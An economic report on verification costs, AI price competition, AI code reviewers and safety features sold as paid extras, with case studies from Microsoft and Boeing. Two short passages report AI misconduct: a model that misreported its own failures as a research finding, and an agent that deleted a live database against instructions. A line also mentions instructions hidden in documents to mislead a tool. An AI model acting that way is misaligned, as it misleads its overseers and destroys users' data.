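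In early 2025, most companies in some thin-margin industries neither used AI nor planned to: 86% in retail and distribution, 88% in hotels and catering, and 90% in transport and storage. By contrast, 43% of information and communication companies already used it. Surveys of AI users from that period therefore include few of the thin-margin companies most relevant to this report.

These figures don't show that margin or size affects checking, and they can't establish that companies underinvest in it. Researchers could learn more by matching survey answers to company accounts, as Cohn and Wardlaw did with injury records. The government repeated its survey in 2026 with 3,503 interviews (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). Matching a sample like this to accounts would let researchers compare companies of the same size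 with different margins. Many small companies don't publish a profit figure, so researchers might have to ask for one. They would also need to ask how long people spend checking each output and how many errors they find.

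## How price competition among AI vendors changes the cost of checking

The UK survey asked about checking by people. Their time costs about as much as it did a year ago, but the AI tools they check have become much cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that this widening cost gap pushes companies to use unchecked AI work.

### Two cost curves

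Catalini, Hui and Wu give each task two costs. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

H measures how complicated the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the company's private data. Doubling K halves the cost. The second is the cost of having a person judge the result:

cost to verify = w × t / S

The formula for the cost of checking includes the expert's wage, the expert's experience, and the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. It doesn't include computing power, so cheaper computing lowers the cost of producing the work but not the cost of checking it. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether an investment was good. Experienced people check faster, but their checks cost more if their wages rise faster than their speed.

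In the model, a company automates a task when AI costs less than a worker. It can afford to verify the result if doing so costs less than its verification budget, B, which is the most it will pay for safety. The Runaway Risk Zone is the paper's term for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Cheaper computing moves more tasks into this zone, and competition gives companies a reason to automate them anyway.

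Reviewers may also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it first, and companies now give much of the entry-level work to AI. *Seeing real value from AI* cites research in which employment among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 16%.

The size of the Runaway Risk Zone depends on who pays for errors as well as on technology. If the warranty company bears the whole loss from an error, it will pay up to $0.64 for a check that costs $0.25, and its claims are safe to automate. If it bears only a quarter of the loss, it will pay up to $0.16, which is less than the check costs, and the same claims fall into the zone even though the tool and the clerk are the same.

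### Does human checking set the limit?

The claim that human time limits verification is partly true by definition. Catalini, Hui and Wu count a check as verification only while a machine can't do it. Once software can do the check automatically, such as by running a program to see whether it works, they count it as ordinary production. If software took over nine tenths of the warranty clerk's check, the company would pay for 2.5 cents of human time per case instead of 25 cents. Human checking would still be the limit in their model, but whether that limit matters depends on how much work remains for people.

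The formula can also overstate the cost of a check because it counts all the time until the truth is known. A lawyer may not learn for weeks that a filing cites an invented case, but looking the case up takes about a minute. The paper justifies counting the wait by pointing out that someone is responsible for the error until it is discovered, but a quick lookup ends that wait.

Even firms that can easily afford cheap checks sometimes skip them. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed a court motion with fabricated citations that opposing lawyers caught, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who wrote the article, calls the time spent checking AI output a "verification tax", which varies a lot between tasks. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% in customer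 support, where answers are standardised and easy to judge. In another trial, experienced programmers working on their own code took about 19% longer with AI tools.

Unverified AI work can be valuable, but the model also gives it zero or negative value. A tool that gets 2% of warranty claims wrong still gets 98% right without a clerk checking them. For many tasks, using the tool unchecked is the best choice for everyone.

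### What happened to AI prices

Vendors charge for AI models by the token, a fragment of a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class.

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen faster, because each class of model also improves. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

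A buyer's bill may fall less than the token price if newer models use more tokens for each task. Toby Ord argues that recent models improve largely by producing longer outputs. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that this matters but notes that the cost of reaching a given capability still falls fast.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices for their cheapest and most expensive models. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes up to September. Anthropic's November price comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Google's prices come from Google Cloud. The table gives the price per million input tokens, followed by the price per million output tokens.

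| Type of model | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Luna, its cheapest | $1 / $6 (June) | $0.10 / $0.50 (September) |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 (June) | $2 / $10 (September) |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 (July) | $4 / $20 (September) |
| Anthropic Fable, its most expensive | $10 / $50 (June) | $8 / $40 (November) |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 (to November 30) | $4 / $20 (from December 1) |
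| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 (to December 31) | $1.50 / $7.50 (from January 2027) |

Google's prices double because introductory discounts end. The table understates the fall in Anthropic's prices for some users. In September the company kept Fable's main prices the same but charged 75% less for text the model had already processed. Woolf estimates that this lowered the total cost of using Fable for programming by 70% to 75%.

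Competition is one reason for the price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Lower operating costs are another reason. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that its engineers, with help from the model, made Sol 20% cheaper to run. OpenAI also estimates that Luna does a task about as well as the best models of a year earlier for 6% of the price.

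Buyers responded by using more AI. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to AI models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level while total spending rose. Vercel's customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. If part of that increase is output that somebody should read, there is more to check.

### The same check with a cheaper tool

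Suppose the warranty company's tool runs on Luna, reads 100,000 tokens for each case and writes 10,000. The clerk's check still costs 25 cents.

| Luna price | AI cost per case | AI plus check | Check's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2026 | 16.0 cents | 41.0 cents | 61% |
| July 30, 2026 | 3.2 cents | 28.2 cents | 89% |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.5 cents | 26.5 cents | 94% |

The AI cost falls by 91%, but the combined cost falls by only 35%. Even if the AI were free, a checked case would still cost 25 cents, so a manager looking for further savings will now find almost all of them in the check.

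But the check's share of the cost is no reason to drop it, because the clerk prevents 64 cents of damage for 25 cents in every row. Dropping the check saves 25 cents both before and after the price cuts, but it becomes more tempting if cheaper AI lowers the price the company can charge its own customers. Twenty-five cents is 2.5% of a $10 fee but 12.5% of a $2 fee, and more customers will leave for a competitor that is 12.5% cheaper.

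Cheaper AI can also make checking affordable. The company that earned 30 cents a case and bore the whole loss lost 11 cents a case even with the check. If its AI cost falls by 14.5 cents a case, it makes 3.5 cents with the check and can keep the tool. This works only if its vendor passes on the saving and its customers don't then negotiate lower prices that cancel it out.

The price cuts do more harm where they make new uses profitable. Suppose the company could also use the tool to sort customer messages, and sorting each message is worth 10 cents to it. The tool gets 2% wrong, and each error costs $10, of which the company bears a quarter. At June's price of 16 cents a message, the company wouldn't use the tool. At 1.5 cents, it gains 3.5 cents a message after its own expected loss of 5 cents. But the total expected loss from errors, including the part others bear, is 20 cents a message,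 so using the tool causes a net loss of 11.5 cents. Adding the 25-cent check wouldn't help, because it would prevent only 16 cents of that loss. The company shouldn't use the tool for this task, and it wouldn't if it had to pay for the whole loss.

### The vendor's own testing

Price competition may also affect how well vendors test their models before selling them. Testing a new model costs about the same however many tokens the vendor later sells. If the price halves and sales don't double, the vendor has less revenue to pay for testing. Customers can't see most of this testing, so a vendor can cut it without losing sales until something goes wrong. Klein and Leffler's argument applies here too, since a vendor that earns little from each customer loses little when one leaves.

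Woolf points out that many users can try a competing model by changing one setting. Vendors therefore can't count on as much future profit, and they can lose customers quickly when quality is poor. Woolf calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, released on September 22, a dud. OpenAI released the much better GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Competition probably hurried the second release and may have hurried the first.

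Customers noticed that fault because it affected everyday work. They would take much longer to notice a model that reveals one customer's record to another once in 100,000 cases. A company with 10,000 cases a year would have such a leak once in ten years on average. Competition should therefore encourage vendors to test for common, visible errors much more than for rare or hidden ones.

Catalini is more optimistic about vendors that take responsibility for their products. Murray quotes Catalini's phrase "liability as a service", which means selling AI work with a promise to pay if it is wrong. Such a vendor would want to test for rare errors as well, because it would have to pay for them.

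The price cuts alone don't show that vendors test less. Some came from cheaper ways of running the models, and Woolf sees no sign that vendors sacrificed output quality. Neither fact shows how much vendors spend on testing.

Frequent new models also leave more testing to the buyer. OpenAI offered three versions of Sol between late June and the end of September, and it advises businesses to run their own evaluations to find out where a cheaper model works equally well. A local evaluation costs the billing office about $1,100. If a new model saves 14.5 cents a claim, an office with 50,000 claims a year saves $7,250 and can afford to test before it switches. An office with 5,000 claims saves only $725, less than the price of the test, so it must either keep the old model or switch without testing.

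The price difference between two AI models is a poor guide to how many more errors the cheaper one makes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models as code reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public software projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The models had to find the bug without being told there was one. The table compares models of the same generation. A bug counts as found if it was among the model's five most serious findings.

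| Reviewer | Bugs found | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | $1.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% | $1.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | $2.97 |

OpenAI's cheap model did almost as well at finding bugs as its expensive one, for about a third of the price. Anthropic's cheaper model missed many more bugs than Opus 5. These results cover only bug finding, and a model that does it well may still be bad at protecting private data.

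### Letting AI do the checking

Cheaper AI also makes automated checking cheaper. At Luna's July price, the reviews that cost Yang and colleagues 62 cents would cost about 12 cents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is no longer worth its cost. Programmers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and as AI reviewers improve, people find fewer errors that the AI missed.

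Yang and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Their test contains equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught at the time and bugs they missed, so the human reviewers score 50% by design. In February 2026 the best AI reviewer found 47.7% of the bugs, and by July Opus 5 found 71.9%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs the humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the humans and Opus 5 found 82.1%.

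A human reviewer therefore adds about ten percentage points to the share of bugs caught after Opus 5 has reviewed a change. Suppose a human review costs $30 and one change in ten contains a bug. Without an AI review, the human review is worth buying if a bug costs more than $600. After an AI review, it is worth buying only if a bug costs more than about $2,900. Many companies could reasonably stop paying for human review of minor changes, but a bug in a payment system can easily cost more than $2,900.

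*The End of Code Review* also describes AI reviews as instant and deterministic, but Opus 5 took almost ten minutes on average, and Yang and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer's behaviour varies between attempts.

The warranty company could use an AI reviewer to decide which cases its clerk should read. Suppose the reviewer costs 2 cents a case and flags 70% of the wrong cases and 5% of the correct ones. The clerk then reads 6.3% of all cases, and the total cost is 3.6 cents a case. If the clerk still recognises 80% of the errors in the flagged cases, this process stops 56% of all errors.

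A company that bears a quarter of the loss would save 11.2 cents a case by spending 3.6 cents, so it would buy this check even though it refused the one that cost $0.25. Cheap automated checking could therefore lead companies to check more without any change in the law or in their margins.

A company that bears the whole loss would check less than before, because having the clerk read the unflagged cases too would cost another 23 cents a case and prevent only 19 cents of damage. Compared with having the clerk read everything, the share of errors reaching customers would rise from 20% to 44%, but the combined cost of checks and errors would fall by about two cents a case.

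### What AI reviewers miss

These savings depend on the number of false alarms. If the AI reviewer flagged more than about 36% of the correct cases, the company that bears a quarter of the loss would be better off without it. Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the models found, but they did not measure how many of the models' other comments were wrong.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, come closer to measuring false alarms. They gave nine AI reviewers 174 code changes with known bugs and had other AI models judge whether each comment was useful. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A buyer who judged it by how sensible its comments sound would think it much better than it is. The first version of the test, *CR-Bench* (2026), found that reviewers designed to find every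 problem can raise so many false alarms that the real problems are hard to spot.

The best reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* found only about a third of the bugs, far fewer than Opus 5 found in Yang and colleagues' test. Much of this difference probably comes from the older models and harder bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*, where every bug had escaped the original review. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of those bugs and 33.4% of the bugs of that kind in Yang and colleagues' test.

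AI reviewers also do worse when they need to know how a particular company works. The models that Yang and colleagues tested performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 code changes from a large company's private projects. Only 23% of the bugs in those changes were visible in the changed code itself, compared with 46% in the public projects. A reviewer of warranty claims could have the same problem if the right answer depends on an old manufacturer agreement that isn't in the file.

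Working with an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily help a person find additional serious errors. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert programmers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

An AI reviewer may also miss some of the tool's errors because it has the same weaknesses. If the warranty company's reviewer flagged only 20% of the tool's errors for that reason, the company that bears a quarter of the loss would spend 3.3 cents per case on checking to save 3.2 cents.

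Tests at the research group Epoch AI give some reason to worry about this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the group's own work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer built on the same model could accept that conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, some of them newer, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

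Using a model from a different vendor as the reviewer may help. Yang and colleagues similarly scored their results with judges from three companies to limit any bias towards models of the same family. But models from different vendors can still share mistakes, so a buyer needs to measure how many errors the reviewer catches in the buyer's own cases.

The warranty company needs about 81 known errors to estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 2%, its clerk would have to read at least 4,000 cases to find that many, at a cost of about $1,000. A company with a million cases a year would pay a tenth of a cent per case for this, while one with 10,000 cases would pay ten cents per case, five times the price of the AI review.

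## Safety features sold as extras and settings left to the customer

The warranty company would need to do less of its own testing if every plan from its vendor included evaluation tools and detailed records of what the AI did. Vendors often charge extra for these features, even when adding them to a cheaper plan would cost almost nothing.

### Why a vendor holds features back

Suppose a vendor sells an AI tool to a hospital group and to the billing office. Both could use audit logs, which record who used the tool, what data it read and what it did. The table shows the most each customer would pay per month. For now, assume serving a customer costs the vendor nothing, with or without logs.

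| Customer | Tool without logs | Tool with logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hospital group | $60 | $100 |
| Billing office | $35 | $40 |

If the vendor sells only the version with logs, it can charge $40 and earn $80 from the two customers, or charge $100 and sell only to the hospital group. It earns more at $100, so the office goes without the tool.

Now suppose the vendor also offers a version without logs for $35. The hospital group values that version at $60, so buying it would leave the group $25 better off. To keep the group from switching, the vendor has to cut the price of the full version to $75. The vendor then earns $110 in total. The hospital group saves $25, and the office pays exactly what the version without logs is worth to it, so nobody is worse off.

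*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes manufacturers that deliberately reduce the quality of part of their output for this purpose, and points out that this can make everyone better off. One of its examples is a cheap IBM laser printer that was almost identical to the expensive model, except that IBM had added instructions that made it print at half the speed.

The result is worse if the office values logs more. Suppose it would pay $52, rather than $40, for the tool with logs. With a single version, the vendor would charge $52 and earn $104, and both customers would have logs. But the vendor still earns more, $110, by selling the office a version without logs for $35 and the hospital group a version with logs for $75. The hospital group then pays $23 more than it would have, the vendor gains $6, and the $17 that the logs were worth to the office is lost.

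The general model comes from Mussa and Rosen, in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, which appeared in 1978. In it, the seller offers every buyer the same menu of prices and qualities. If the vendor adds a feature to the cheap version, it can raise that version's price by x, the feature's value to the office. But if the feature is worth y to the hospital group, the cheap version becomes more tempting to the group by y − x, and the vendor has to cut the price of the full version by that amount. Its gain is

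x − (y − x) = 2x − y.

The logs are worth $40 to the hospital group, so the vendor gives them to the office only if the office values them at more than $20. With ten offices for each hospital group, the threshold would be much lower, because the vendor would collect the office's value for the logs ten times and lose the difference between that value and $40 only once.

*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) shows that withholding a feature to create a reduced version doesn't raise profit if all customers value that version at the same fraction of the full one. If removing the logs made the tool 40% less valuable to both customers in the first example, selling two versions would earn the vendor only $88, less than the $100 it could earn from the hospital group alone.

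A vendor should therefore hold back features that, relative to the rest of the product, matter much more to big customers. Single sign-on is a good candidate. It lets employees log in to every program with their work account, and lets the employer remove a departing employee's access to all of them at once. An organisation with 5,000 employees badly needs this, while an office with five can delete an account by hand.

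A vendor that sells only one version may leave safety out for another reason. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist chooses quality to suit the customer who is only just willing to buy, because prices don't reflect how much the other customers value quality. Suppose three customers would pay $60, $55 and $50 for a tool, and the vendor charges $50. A built-in evaluation feature would be worth $15, $15 and $2 to them, or $32 in total, and would cost the vendor $8 per customer, or $24. But the vendor can raise its price by only $2 without losing the third customer, so adding the feature would reduce its profit by $18. Adding it, dropping the third customer and charging the others $70 would reduce profit even more.

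A company with thin margins is likely to be that third customer, since a small price rise can make the tool unprofitable for it. If it also bears little of the loss from errors, it will put little value on evaluation, and companies that would have paid for the feature won't get it either.

These models include only the vendor and its customers. A filter that stops the billing office's tool from revealing a patient's diagnosis to a stranger may be worth thousands of dollars to the patient but little to any buyer. Reserving the filter for a better plan wouldn't persuade the hospital group to upgrade, so the vendor has no reason to do that. The vendor also has little reason to include the filter at all, unless lawsuits or bad publicity would hurt it.

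### Where AI vendors have put these features

OpenAI and Anthropic sell chatbots to organisations under several plans. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud platforms, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells AI tools to programmers. The table gives the terms on the dates shown, mostly when the vendor launched a feature or changed its price. Vendors often move features between plans, so some may now be in different plans.

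| Feature | Vendor and date | Where it was | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | OpenAI, August 2023 | Top plan (Enterprise) | Buyer and people in its records |
| Administrator controls | OpenAI, January 2024 | Middle plan (Team) and above | Buyer |
| Control over how long the vendor keeps chats | OpenAI, 2024 | Top plan | Buyer and people in its records |
| Single sign-on and audit logs | Anthropic, September 2024 | Top plan (Enterprise) | Buyer and people in its records |
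| Content filters | Microsoft, 2023 | Standard, on by default | Users and outsiders |
| Tool for detecting harmful content | OpenAI, September 2024 | Free to developers | Users and outsiders |
| Content filters | Amazon, December 2024 | Metered, $0.15 per 1,000 blocks of text | Users and outsiders |
| Evaluation by the buyer's own staff | Amazon, April 2024 | Metered, $0.21 per task plus use of the model | Buyer and outsiders |
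| Automated code review | GitHub, April 2025 | Paid plans | Buyer and outsiders |

Single sign-on and audit logs were in the most expensive plans, as the theory of versioning predicts. Filters against harmful content were free or standard at two vendors. Vendors have their own reason to want customers to use these filters, since a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice makes the news whichever plan the customer bought. The pattern doesn't prove that vendors withhold logs to push large customers into more expensive plans. Large customers also need more help with installation, and a vendor may have built the features for them first.

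When safety features are metered, the buyer decides how much to use. Amazon charges for filtering in blocks of up to 1,000 characters. The warranty company's tool reads and writes about 110,000 tokens per case, or roughly 440,000 characters, so filtering everything would cost about 6.6 cents per case at Amazon's 2024 price. The AI itself costs 1.5 cents per case at Luna's September 2026 price. The company could filter only what the tool writes, for about 0.6 cents, but it would then miss instructions that an attacker hides in a customer's documents to mislead the tool.

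### Whether customers skip the extras

Customers say they would pay for some protection. Pax8, a marketplace that sells AI and cloud software to small businesses through IT service providers, surveyed businesses in the United States and Europe for a report it published in October 2026. According to IT Business Net's *Pax8 Research Finds Small Businesses Are Building AI Faster Than They Can* (2026), 70% said they would accept a price at least 6% higher in exchange for more control over the storage and use of their data.

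Even if all of them meant it, a vendor could still prefer to sell the control as an extra. For example, a vendor with 100 customers paying $30 a month each earns $3,126 a month if 70 of them buy the control for another $1.80. If it instead includes the control for everyone and charges $31.80, it earns more only if no more than one customer leaves. Some of the 30 who wouldn't buy the control might accept the higher price, but keeping the control optional avoids the risk that they leave over it.

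A business's stated willingness to pay is also weaker evidence than a purchase. The best-documented purchases involve email and aircraft and predate most AI tools.

### Microsoft's paid logs

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's online email service. They had a Microsoft signing key from 2016, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how a customer discovered the break-in before Microsoft did.

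The State Department had bought an expensive licence that included a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had used the log to write a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that flagged unusual access. In mid-June the rule raised several alerts. Although earlier alerts had been false alarms, the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft, which then identified the other 21 organisations.

Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the log. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the break-in a week after the State Department's discovery. It turned on the better logging for the department, but couldn't hand over records it had never collected. At first Microsoft said the hackers had taken the department's data on June 21. Later logs showed that they had first got in on June 6. The victims in the UK lacked the log too, so British investigators couldn't check Microsoft's account of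 what had happened earlier, and neither could anyone else.

So organisations with a lot to lose skipped a paid safety feature, which made the damage harder to assess. But these were government departments and other prominent organisations, not small businesses with thin margins. We also can't tell from 22 victims what share of all Microsoft's customers had bought the log.

Giving everyone the log wouldn't have been enough to catch the hackers. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department's staff, by contrast, had three years of experience with unusual access to mailboxes. A log also can't keep intruders out, and these hackers got in because of Microsoft's mistakes, not the customers'.

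The State Department's purchase helped 21 organisations that had paid nothing towards it. Suppose the log and the staff to read it cost $100,000 a year, and early detection saves each of the 22 organisations $20,000. Together they would save $440,000, but none would buy the log for itself. A customer can therefore underinvest in logs even if it bears the whole loss from a break-in to its own systems.

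In July 2023, the month it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would move the email log and more than 30 other types of log data into its standard audit product. It would also keep standard customers' logs for 180 days instead of 90. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, later reported that every federal agency using the product would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence, and that Microsoft would turn them on automatically.

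The intrusion may have hurried this decision, but it wasn't the only cause. CISA's director said at the time that the agency had been working with Microsoft on the change for over a year, so the talks must have begun well before the break-in. Unlike a billing office, the government was both a large customer and a regulator.

### The Boeing alert

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX gives a more complicated account than the common one, which is that Boeing charged extra for a safety feature.

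Each Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down using data from only one of them. An alert was supposed to warn the pilots if the sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing meant the alert to be standard, as it had been on the previous model since 2006. A dial showing the angle was an optional extra, and fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one.

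In 2015, while fixing a different fault, Boeing's software supplier made the alert depend on the dial. Boeing tested the new software and accepted it without noticing. In August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, Boeing discovered that the alert didn't work on most of the aircraft. It postponed the repair until 2020 and told neither the regulator nor the airlines, whose manuals still described the alert. By the time a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had knowingly delivered an estimated 200 aircraft without a working alert.

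Most of the airlines had declined the dial but believed that the alert came with the aircraft, so they had not refused to pay for the alert. This makes the case poor evidence that customers skip safety features. It is good evidence that a vendor can accidentally tie a standard feature to an optional one and may then not tell its customers.

It is also unclear how much the alert would have helped. Faulty sensor data set off MCAS in both MAX crashes, and Boeing acknowledged to the House Transportation Committee that the alert would help pilots understand the effects of a failed sensor. But in a statement reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, Boeing said that neither the alert nor the dial was necessary for safe operation. The US aviation regulator agreed that safety rules didn't require the alert, but said that once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to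 have a working one. Boeing's *737 MAX software updates* says the company "doesn't put a price on required safety features", but that doesn't settle which features should be required.

The same thing could happen to a buyer of AI tools. Suppose a billing office chooses a plan that lets it block the tool from submitting claims. An update could break the block while the settings page still shows it as switched on. After each update, the office could check the block by telling the tool to submit a dummy claim. This takes a few minutes and can reveal a failure that wouldn't show up in the tool's drafts.

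### Settings left to the customer

Many safety features do nothing until somebody turns them on. Before the billing office connects an AI tool to its files, someone has to decide which employees can log in and how, which records the tool can read, and what it can do without approval. They also have to find out how long the vendor keeps the office's data and whether the vendor can train models on it. If the office builds its own application, it has to control who can read the database and keep passwords out of any code that visitors can see.

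Suppose a medical office needs ten hours, at $60 an hour, to choose safe settings for an AI tool. That costs $600 no matter how many claims the office handles, and 10,000 such offices would pay $6 million. At the same rate, a vendor could spend 500 hours choosing safe defaults for $30,000, which could save most of the offices most of the work. Each office would still have to make some choices, because the vendor doesn't know which employee should see which patient's file. But the vendor can ship the tool with no access and let each office add what it needs.

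Customers may also overestimate how safe they already are, and a customer who thinks the settings are safe won't spend ten hours on them. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) covers a survey of 1,000 leaders of small and medium-sized businesses. It describes them as having basic tools but being dangerously overconfident about what those tools protect against.

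The clearest measurements of safer defaults come from login security. In 2021 Google automatically turned on two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, for more than 150 million people. It reported that the number of those accounts broken into fell by half. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations using its default security settings, which include a similar login check, had 80% less account compromise than its customers overall.

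Both figures come from the companies that made the change. Microsoft compared different organisations, and those on the default settings may have been less attractive targets. Google compared the same people over time, but attacks may also have changed during that period. Still, the effects are large. A default also protects people who would never have opened the settings page, and a discount on an optional feature wouldn't reach them.

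Some tools for building software with AI have left dangerous settings to customers who didn't know the settings existed. In 2025 two employees of Replit, which sells such a tool, scanned 1,645 applications built with Lovable, a competing product. In 170 of them, about one in ten, strangers could read users' information, such as names and email addresses, because the applications lacked proper rules about which database rows each visitor could see. The researchers had an interest in finding faults in a rival's product. They also didn't scan applications written by people, so the result doesn't show that AI makes this mistake more often than programmers do.

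Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar fault in early 2026. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database, including about 1.5 million access tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses. The founder had said that AI wrote all of the code. The missing protection was a free setting that an experienced programmer would have known to look for.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. In response, Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so an agent that makes the same mistake during testing can destroy only test data, even if the customer doesn't know the difference between the two. Companies with few assets have especially little reason to pay for precautions like this one, which limit the damage from a mistake without making it less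 likely.

### Small firms that build their own tools

Many more small businesses may now have to make such decisions. Mousicos (2026), in *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance*, reported that small businesses were building their own AI and failing to control it. Its figures come from Pax8's October survey of 1,150 owners and managers involved in technology decisions at companies with 5 to 499 employees.

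*Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI* (Constantin, 2026) gives most of the results by country. The table shows percentages of businesses that use AI, except in the last column, which shows percentages of those that build their own AI.

| Country | People surveyed | Built AI now in regular use | Found unapproved AI in past six months | Formal, documented review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
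| United States | 400 | 81% | 42% | 36% |
| Sweden | 200 | 76% | 55% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 350 | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| Germany | 200 | 52% | 19% | Between 23% and 45% |

The 36% in Mousicos's account covers only US companies that build their own AI, which is easy to miss. Another 41% of these companies consistently review what they build but don't document it, and the remaining 23% do neither. For a company with six employees, having the owner try out each new tool may be adequate, even if nobody writes a report.

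Swedish companies were the most likely to review their own AI formally and the most likely to find unapproved AI. They may have more of it, since more of them are building AI agents. But a company that looks harder also finds more, so the low German figure could mean that employees follow the rules or that nobody has checked.

About half of the builders were developing automated workflows that connect AI to other business systems, and 46% were building or testing agents that carry out several steps on their own. A workflow that sorts newsletters needs little protection, but one connected to the company's accounts can pay the wrong supplier. Because the company built the workflow itself, it has no vendor to fix the permissions.

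The survey probably overrepresents enthusiastic users. *SMBs and AI* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that in Pax8's previous survey, 61% of US small businesses were using AI every day and another 29% were experimenting with it. IDC (2026), a market research company, found that only 6.3% of small and medium-sized businesses weren't using AI in 2025, but the UK government's telephone survey found that about 16% of companies used it in early 2025. Countries and definitions differ, but people who agree to answer a technology company's questions about AI are unlikely to be typical. Pax8 also has a commercial interest in the results. Its president concluded from them that small businesses need "trusted partners", and Pax8's customers include the service providers who would fill that role.

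The survey suggests that checking AI output takes small businesses mostly time rather than money. Of the decision-makers, 55% personally spent at least three hours a week reviewing, editing or fact-checking AI output. At $60 an hour, three hours a week comes to about $9,000 a year, almost a third of the billing office's profit. Some of that time goes to editing that the owner would also have done on an employee's draft.

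The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US nonprofit, advises small businesses to have a person review everything that AI generates. This is practical for a company that uses AI to write a few letters a day, but if an agent handles 1,000 messages a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. A company with that many messages depends much more on what the agent has permission to do and on having a record of what it did.

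Unpredictable bills may discourage small businesses from using metered protection. IT Business Net reports that 49% of paying AI customers in Pax8's survey had been charged more than they expected at least once in the previous year. An owner trying to lower the next bill might switch off a filter that costs four times as much as the AI it protects, without checking what it has blocked.

### What it would cost to include everything

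Vendors can reasonably object to putting every safety feature in the cheapest plan. Someone has to pay for storing logs, running filters and helping customers who lock themselves out, and a higher entry price would drive some customers away.

Whether this objection is right depends on how much the billing office would pay for the tool with logs. Suppose a law required logs in every version. If the office would pay only $40, the vendor would go back to charging $100 and lose the office as a customer. The office might then paste patients' records into a free chatbot with no logs. If the office would pay $52, the vendor would charge both the office and the hospital group $52, and both would have logs, as the law intended.

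But this assumes that logs cost the vendor nothing. If they cost $8 per customer, the vendor would earn $88 by selling to both customers at $52 and $92 by selling only to the hospital group at $100, so the office would lose the tool after all. A fairly small cost can therefore determine whether a requirement protects small customers or excludes them.

Competition between vendors would make it harder to charge $100, but wouldn't necessarily put logs in the cheapest plan. If competition drove prices down to cost, a plan with logs would cost $8 more than one without. An office that values logs at $5 would choose the plan without them. That choice is best overall if outsiders would gain less than $3 from the logs, but it is underinvestment if they would gain more.

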